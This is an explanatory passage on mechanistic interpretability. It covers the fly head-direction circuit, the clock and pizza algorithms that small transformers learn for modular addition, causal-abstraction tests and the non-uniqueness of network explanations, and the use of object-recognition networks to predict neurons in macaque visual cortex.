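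Yad and Nabila's attempt to repair their networks partly supports this. In networks trained to tolerate noise, they readjusted about 30 numbers, one for each cell type. Errors on differently filtered wiring from the same fly fell from 45 to 8 degrees, but errors on another fly's wiring fell only from 88 to 57. A few adjustments to an existing solution are evidently not always enough, even when a separate fit would succeed.

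Some properties depend less on exact settings. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compares simulations of the real and shuffled compass wiring under many combinations of unknown parameters. In 86% of the plausible cases, the real circuit moved its bump in the direction the anatomy implies. About half of the shuffled circuits that could add up turns did so in the wrong direction.

The algorithm also extends beyond flies. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the corresponding circuits of the fly and the locust. Both worked as ring attractors, although their patterns of inhibition differ. The fly's circuit responded faster to turns, and the locust's was less affected by noise. This is multiple realisation in Marr's sense, so the algorithm passes the transfer test even though the trained settings fail it.

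Even for a single fly, the activity of the compass neurons does not determine how the other cells behave. Biswas and colleagues found three solutions that fit the recorded compass neurons about equally well but make different predictions about the Δ7 neurons. Recording from the Δ7 neurons could distinguish between the solutions.

### Why the compass was tractable

The compass was an unusually easy case. It represents one variable, and an experimenter can compare its estimate with the fly's turns at every moment. The neurons are laid out in a ring, so the bump is visible under a microscope. The theory also came about twenty years before the recordings, so researchers knew which connections and behaviour to look for. Jonas and Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on the microprocessor without a comparable theory to guide them to the adder.

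Similar work is possible in mammals, but harder. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied neurons linked to aggression in male mice. The activity of these neurons can settle at any point along a line instead of a ring, and this case, too, involves a single continuous quantity. The researchers note that direct tests in mammals have been difficult because experimenters must target particular neurons within a group.

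Reasoning and language offer few of these advantages. A person following a story keeps track of characters, places and what each character knows. Nobody has a complete list of these variables or can measure their correct values from moment to moment, and one equation is unlikely to cover them all. Researchers may do better with narrower abilities, where they can specify in advance what a circuit has to track. Such theories are easier to test in artificial networks, but the units in these networks are rarely arranged in a way that shows what they represent. Some networks also represent numbers as positions on a circle, but researchers have to find the circle mathematically.

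## A small network that adds: recovering its algorithm from the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represents numbers as positions on a circle, and this is the only kind of sum it can do. Nobody specified a procedure for it to follow. The researchers recovered the one it learned in training by studying its weights and activations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

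### A late jump in accuracy

The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind large language models. It works in four stages.

1. It looks up an embedding, a list of 128 learned numbers, for each of the two inputs, a and b.
2. Four components called attention heads combine the two embeddings. The share that each input gets depends on what the inputs are.
3. A layer of 512 units takes weighted sums of the result and sets negative ones to zero.
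4. The output weights turn the units' activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The highest score is the network's answer.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them for training and kept the rest for testing. After about 1,400 passes through the training questions, the network had memorised their answers but still did badly on the test questions. Its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking". Memorisation alone could not have produced this accuracy on new questions, so the network must have acquired a general method.

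### Adding numbers by adding angles

The method places each number on several circles. A whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round a circle. The embedding then represents a by the cosine and sine of an angle:

w = 2πk/113

a → cos(wa), sin(wa)

Adding two numbers now means adding their angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network has the cosines and sines of the separate angles, and it can get those of the sum by multiplying them:

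cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the output weights can store them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

Suppose the modulus is 7, with a = 3 and b = 6. At k = 1, consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6.

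cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2, and 3 + 6 = 9 does leave a remainder of 2. The scores for all seven answers are as follows:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
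| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only by 0.38. With all three, the lead is 3.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. With 113 numbers, the lead from a single frequency is much smaller. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves puts it far below the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

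### Evidence that the network uses this method

Nanda and colleagues found the circles by using a Fourier transform to break the weights down into waves. Random weights would contain some of every frequency. The embedding had a significant amount of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later stages used five of those. For 433 of the 512 units, one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. A sum of the five waves cos(w(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient for each, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million output scores.

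Regular patterns like these could be by-products, as the chip's rhythms were, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network's computation and measured the effect on the loss, the error that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the five waves, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer an equal chance.

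They also replaced the activations of the 433 units with values calculated from simple wave formulas. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. This nearly passes the replacement test, but they left the other 79 units unchanged. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) does better on this test. It builds idealised networks entirely from cosine and square waves, and proves that these networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of units grows.

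The account also suggests ways to control the network, such as turning the combined angle by w at each frequency, which should make every answer one higher. Nanda and colleagues did not report a test of this kind. Their removals show what the network depends on, but making it produce a chosen wrong answer would be stronger evidence of control.

The angle identities require products, but ordinary units add their inputs. An attention head can multiply, because the share it gives to an input depends on both inputs and multiplies the information that the head passes on. Two of the four heads do this, for frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly strengthen the signals from the embedding. The 512 units must therefore do much of the remaining multiplication. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Nanda and colleagues described what goes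 into and comes out of these units, but not how the units turn one into the other.

### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its development during training with two progress measures. The first is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores. The second is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has only memorised the answers, but it should raise the loss of one that uses the circles.

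The measures divide training into three phases. The network memorises the training questions during the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400 it gradually builds the circles, although its accuracy on the test questions hardly changes. The memorised answers then fade, and accuracy jumps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which hampers the general one until this last phase.

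Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights, makes the network drop its memorised answers even though they were already correct. Memorising needs more weight for every extra question, while the circles need the same amount however many questions there are. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalised, and networks trained on at least 60% of the questions generalised straight away. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a family of circuits that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that no others matter much for the loss in this task.

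This explains why a jump occurs but does not predict when it will happen. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights all finished memorising after about 1,400 passes, yet they generalised at different times and settled on different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of the critical point. Their measures also rely on the key frequencies, which they identified from the fully trained network.

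### The clock and the pizza

The other four networks used the same algorithm, as did networks with different moduli and amounts of training data. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in architecture can lead to a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. Fixed attention can only add the embeddings together, so it can't supply the products, but the networks that used it still learned to add perfectly.

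Zhong and colleagues call Nanda's method the clock and the alternative the pizza. The pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between a and b:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket on the right points in a direction equal to half the combined angle. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region around each line forms two opposite slices. The units then double the angle. They can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of units can compute an absolute value. If the midpoint is on the far side of the centre, its angle is 180 degrees out, but doubling turns this into a full circle and the error disappears. The resulting score is approximately

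|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock's score is the second factor alone. The pizza's extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on the difference between the inputs. In the example with modulus 7, the sums 1 + 1, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 all give 2. At k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.22. The last score is low because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. At k = 2 the same pair scores 0.90, so a second circle can make up for the low score on the first.

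This difference allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, on a scale where 0 means that a − b alone determines the score. The result was 0.17 for a typical network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%. The reduced network answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. These predicted failures are better evidence for the prediction test than a good fit to the intact network, because the intact network gives the same answers under either algorithm.

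Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher level of attention. But by a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and about 6 to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks' algorithms for later study.

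### A more general algorithm

If two networks can perform the same task perfectly using different algorithms, an explanation of one may not pass the transfer test. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a sufficiently abstract explanation can pass. They compare the clock and pizza algorithms to two programs that run the same search, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

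Their proposal builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem works here because 7 × 13 = 91, but 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be factored this way.

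McCracken and colleagues claim that the networks use an approximate version. At frequency k = 14, the numbers c, c ± 8 and c ± 16 are close together on the circle modulo 113, so this frequency hardly distinguishes them. At k = 35, the neighbours of c are c ± 42 and c ± 29. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group, and only c is in both groups. The real groups are larger and have no sharp edges, so the network needs more than two frequencies to separate the right answer clearly.

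The number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks showed the same trend. In networks of one to four layers, waves closely fitted the inputs to the first-layer units. The networks also tended to learn frequencies that give exact groups when the modulus allowed it, as 66 does.

The claim is weaker than it sounds, because any unit that follows a wave responds most strongly to such a group. McCracken and colleagues say this in their proof, so the claim needs evidence that the units really follow waves. They also don't know why networks with embeddings or extra layers use only a few frequencies, while simpler ones use all of them. In an appendix, they place the common algorithm at Marr's computational level. It fits the algorithmic level better, because the problem is modular addition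 and combining approximate groups is one way to solve it.

In a follow-up that challenges the clock more directly, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as Zhong and colleagues' own examples. In both the supposed clocks and the pizzas, the inputs to each group of units formed a disc like the pizza's midpoints, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. The final scores also formed similar rings in both. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. But Zhong and colleagues had measured a clear difference between the two in how much the right answer's score depends on a − b. Both findings could hold if networks with the same overall shapes differ in the details, so whether the algorithms count as the same depends on how much detail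 the description has to match.

Some work extends the account to other operations. Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to need a different and less readable algorithm, with almost every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 6 = 3³ and 4 = 3⁴. To multiply 6 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The answer is therefore 3¹ = 3, which matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the network's embedding again contained only a few frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training leads networks to wave-like representations for a broad family of such operations.

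### Explanations that give guarantees

We can also judge an explanation by whether it helps prove something about the network. Running the network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding, but this is impractical when there are too many inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes using the explanation to shorten the proof. A program takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this tests the explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a more faithful explanation allows a higher guarantee from a shorter calculation.

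The first study used networks that pick the largest number from a list. Its main obstacle was that every part of an explanation is slightly wrong, and the errors follow no known pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every error, so the guarantee weakens as the errors accumulate.

Yip and colleagues applied the method to the stage that Nanda and colleagues had left open, in a network that uses the pizza. Each unit responds most strongly at a particular angle φ, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each unit, and the exact area is known:

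∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

Each unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The formula explains how these units double the angle even though they cannot multiply. Yip and colleagues also used the formula to prove a meaningful limit on this layer's error without running the layer on every pair of inputs.

The guarantees can also expose gaps in an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. One explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. The researchers found that many of those remaining networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A rival explanation based on exact groups gave no useful guarantee for any network. This doesn't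 prove the rival explanation false, but it doesn't account for enough of the networks' behavior.

### Why so much was recoverable

Nanda and colleagues could inspect and alter every part of the network and check the results on every possible question. They also knew exactly what the network computes, as engineers who study chips do, and the mathematics of waves was already well developed. Weight decay also helped by removing most of the memorised answers that would have obscured the circles. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the progress measures apply only to this task.

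The network also had only one task, so nearly everything in it served the same calculation. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that large language models may use several mechanisms, some more reliable than others, to produce one answer, and that if one fails, others can take over. But in the network that adds, removing any one of the five frequencies clearly harmed performance.

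## When several algorithms fit the same network

The clock and the pizza are two algorithms that different networks may use for the same task. A harder problem arises when two algorithms seem to fit one network. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if only one algorithm passes the tests that researchers set. To check this, researchers first need to define what it means for a network to run an algorithm.

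### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Giving the right answers is not enough, because a stored list of answers would do that too. Causal abstraction also requires the algorithm's intermediate steps to correspond to something inside the network. The usual test has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones.
2. Draw up a map that assigns a separate group of units to each variable and says which activations count as which value.
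3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of one group. Then run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that group with the recorded activations.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether it gives the same answer as the network.

The share of swaps that give matching answers is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the test with a task from animal psychology. The animal sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. For two circles and two squares, the correct answer is "yes", because both pairs match. For a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, it is also "yes", because both pairs differ. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons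 have not shown that they can.

The following network, adapted from theirs, does the task with four numbers:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄

A second layer of four units supplies the parts of the last formula. The answer is "yes" if y is 0.

The obvious candidate, which we can call the pairs algorithm, has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether x₁ equals x₂, B₂ records whether x₃ equals x₄, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. The map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which counts as "match" when both units are 0. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. One swap looks like this:

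| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | match, differ | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | differ, match | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | differ, differ | yes |

Both original answers were "no", so the swap did more than copy an answer from one run to the other. If each input value is 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs, so each variable has 256 combinations of base and source. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

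The test can also reject an algorithm that always gives the right answer. Suppose a crossed algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then outputs "yes" if the two results agree. With zeros and ones, it gives the same answers as the pairs algorithm, because both output "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four h units to 0, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. The crossed algorithm uses that comparison and the layer doesn't preserve it, so no map can make the algorithm fit.

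### Counting the explanations of very small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They used networks with two inputs and two hidden layers, which were small enough to search exhaustively. One network had three units in each hidden layer and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

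Researchers usually search for a network's algorithm in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its units do. Others start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it passes the swapping test.

| What they searched for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
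| Circuits | The circuit computes XOR perfectly without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates | Each unit's activations are consistent with its gate | 536 per circuit on average |
| Places for either of two chosen algorithms | Every swap gives matching answers | 159, with some for each algorithm |

Some of this variety comes from the cutoff the researcher chooses between 0 and 1. In a second XOR network, one circuit had 24 valid readings. One unit was a NAND gate in half of them and a NOR gate in the other half. A NOR gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. Only the unit's cutoff changed, from −0.003 to 0.321.

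The counts can also overstate how deep the disagreement is. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four passed. All four are versions of "at least one input is 1, but not both", and two of them use the same units with the labels reversed. However, either of two units could be interpreted as computing "at least one", so the location was still ambiguous.

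As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, although the number no longer clearly fell after four functions. The problem also persisted on a more complicated task. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly.

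### A map that fits almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Suppose the map may first transform each layer's activations by any reversible formula, however complicated. Any algorithm for a task will then pass every swap on any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
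- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The four-number network doesn't meet the second condition, which is why the crossed algorithm failed. If the inputs are zeros and ones, we can repair the first layer by adding two units that copy x₁ and x₃ and don't affect the output. The layer's activations then determine all four inputs, so a non-linear map can translate them into four other quantities: whether x₁ equals x₃, whether x₂ equals x₄, and the values of x₁ and x₂. To swap the first quantity, we change it, keep the other three and translate the result back into activations.

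For example, take the base 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source 0, 0, 0, 0. In the source, x₁ equals x₃, so the map gives the layer the activations it would have had for 1, 1, 1, 1. The network then outputs "yes", as the crossed algorithm does after the same swap. For each of the two comparisons, the network matches the crossed algorithm on all 256 swaps. But the map, not the network, compares x₁ with x₃.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia, a family of open language models for research. The task is to continue a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers trained a separate neural network to serve as the map. Accuracy on swaps was close to 100% even for models with random weights. The largest model tested,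 with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they could not solve the task. Their success when combined with the map shows that the map itself had learned the task, much as training allowed simulated worm neurons to make a fly's body walk. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training, so the map had not learned a general method. In another experiment, the non-linear maps stayed at about 50% accuracy for one algorithm, so even a map that must exist can be hard to find.

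### Restricting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map can rotate a layer so that a variable corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations instead of a group of units, but it cannot compare values by itself. The pairs algorithm fits the four-number network even without a rotation. For the enlarged network with the two copying units, a short calculation shows that the crossed algorithm fails at least one swap under every linear map of that layer.

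Allowing only groups of units would be too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the pairs task by ordinary training. Researchers could not find the pairs algorithm in groups of units, but found it after rotating a layer. The usual argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. When Geiger and colleagues wrote, nobody had found a large language model that stored one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, although some small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way.

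A linear limit is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but it may hide algorithms that a network uses. Even a linear map can contribute to the result, since Sutter and colleagues found that swaps with linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect that the network stores information linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

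### Preferring explanations that generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition, under which one network can implement many algorithms. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem, arguing that almost any object runs almost any program if any matching of physical states to computational states is allowed. Geiger and colleagues reply that a claim about what a system implements can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with inputs that nobody used to find the matching.

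On zeros and ones, this does not separate the pairs algorithm from the crossed one, but the four-number network also accepts other numbers. For 1, 2, 1, 3, the numbers within each pair differ, so the pairs algorithm outputs "yes". The crossed algorithm outputs "no" because x₁ equals x₃ but x₂ does not equal x₄. In the network, p is 1 and q is 2, so |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) is −1.97, y is 0 and the answer is "yes".

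The pairs algorithm doesn't always match the network either. For 0, 1, 0, 200 it outputs "yes", but y is 0.01 and the network outputs "no". An algorithm with this exception added would fit the network more closely. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler account may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

Some evidence supports this reply for larger models. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which using only linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task. But researchers have to choose the new inputs, and two algorithms may give the same outputs for all of them.

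### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists in other fields also have to choose between theories that fit the same data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi apply their criteria to neural networks. They give most weight to three:

- Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
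- An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity.
- A fruitful explanation is right about data that nobody had when proposing it.

The pairs and crossed algorithms are equally simple by themselves, since each makes two comparisons and then a third. The pairs algorithm is simpler only if we count the map as part of the explanation, because the crossed algorithm needs a map that reconstructs the inputs. The pairs algorithm is also more fruitful because of its success with 1, 2, 1, 3. But the three measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

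Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. This would exclude the crossed algorithm, because the network never makes the comparisons that algorithm uses. The standard still needs a rule for what counts as a match, and the choice of map raises the same question.

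### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks can implement both. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if this happens every time and 1 if it happens half the time, which means the networks are indistinguishable.

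To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list, and two count or look for duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with a sorting algorithm and a counting one averaged 0.01. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of naming who receives something. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

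The idea also applies to the four-number network. Suppose another network actually compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 produce identical hidden-layer activations in the first network but different ones in the second, so no transformation can turn the first network's activations into the second's.

If two models are equivalent, researchers can study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger. But the method can't show which algorithm they share. It also compares activations using linear transformations, so it depends on much the same assumption as linear maps. And before researchers can make the variants, they have to find out which parts matter. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia, they relied on published circuits for this.

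### From evidence to a claim about an algorithm

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose that researchers keep five questions apart:

1. Is the right thing to study a unit, a circuit, or a pattern across many units?
2. Does the system use the information that researchers can read from it?
3. What operation does each part perform?
4. How do these operations depend on one another?
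5. What stays the same in other conditions or other networks?

The answers can send researchers back to the first question, and every answer depends partly on the method of measurement.

The second question is enough to reject the crossed algorithm in the enlarged network. We can read whether x₁ equals x₃ from the two copying units, but deleting them changes none of the answers. The third question is harder because the effects of damage can mislead, as they did with the microprocessor. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in birdsong. Briefly silencing it stops a zebra finch from singing, but after permanent damage the bird recovers. The brief silencing also disrupts other regions, so its immediate effect does not show what the region itself does.

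Experiments on mice illustrate the fourth question. While a mouse waits to move, areas on both sides of its brain hold a plan for the movement. When researchers silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

The proposal is a guide to reasoning, and Hu and colleagues report no experiment in which it led to better explanations. It also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Its advantage is that each question requires its own evidence, so a researcher who has answered the second cannot claim to have answered the third on the same evidence.

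### Effects on prediction and control

When several algorithms fit the same network, any of them can predict its behavior within the range of the tests. The pairs and crossed algorithms agree on every input of zeros and ones, so either can be used for those inputs. Outside that range, choosing the wrong algorithm leads to wrong predictions, as it did for 1, 2, 1, 3. The danger is greater for a language model, because nobody can test it on more than a tiny fraction of possible texts.

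Geiger and colleagues point out that any algorithm that passes the swapping test can be used to control the network's answers. Even the crossed algorithm can, because its map shows which activations to write. But knowing how to produce an effect isn't always enough to prevent it. Someone who wanted to remove a dangerous ability would need to know about every circuit that can supply it, including any backups.

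Finding several algorithms that fit the same network most weakens the claim to have found the one true algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that every network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure, although which explanation is most useful to someone depends on what they already know and want to do. Méloux and colleagues are less sure that a unique explanation can be found. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that give the same predictions.

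In the four-number network, the experiments favour the pairs algorithm over the crossed one. But no experiment could show whether h₁ and h₂ stand for "this pair matches" or "this pair differs", because the same activations encode both. The answer wouldn't affect anything that anyone could predict or change.

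## Image-recognition networks as models of the visual cortex

Networks that recognise objects can predict how neurons in a monkey's brain respond to images, and researchers have used these networks to control those neurons. They have done this even though nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for recognising a cat in a photograph. Researchers who study networks that add or compare numbers can write down candidate algorithms and test them.

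In primates, object recognition depends on a series of brain areas called the ventral stream. The first, V1, contains neurons that respond mainly to edges. Its signals pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where activity indicates which object is in view even when its position, size or angle changes. By the early 2010s, neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well, but had much less success with V4 and IT.

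### From labelling images to predicting neurons

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) searched for a network that was good at recognising objects, then checked whether its units responded like neurons in V4 and IT. For the comparison, they recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while macaques looked at 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables on unrelated backgrounds.

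They compared thousands of small networks and found that those that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen networks and 0.78 when they searched for networks that categorised well. They then built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its settings by how well it categorised a separate set of objects. It matched human performance on a range of recognition tasks.

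To compare this network with the brain, Yamins and colleagues predicted each site's response from a weighted sum of the network's activations:

predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Here the u's are the activations of units in one layer, and the w's are weights fitted separately for each recording site. The weights were fitted on some images, and the predictions were tested on others. The recordings did not affect the rest of the network.

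The score is the percentage of explainable variance that the model accounts for. A neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image, and no model could predict those differences from the image alone. If 80% of the variation in a site's responses depends on the image, and the model accounts for 38.8% of all the variation, its score is 38.8/80, or 48.5%.

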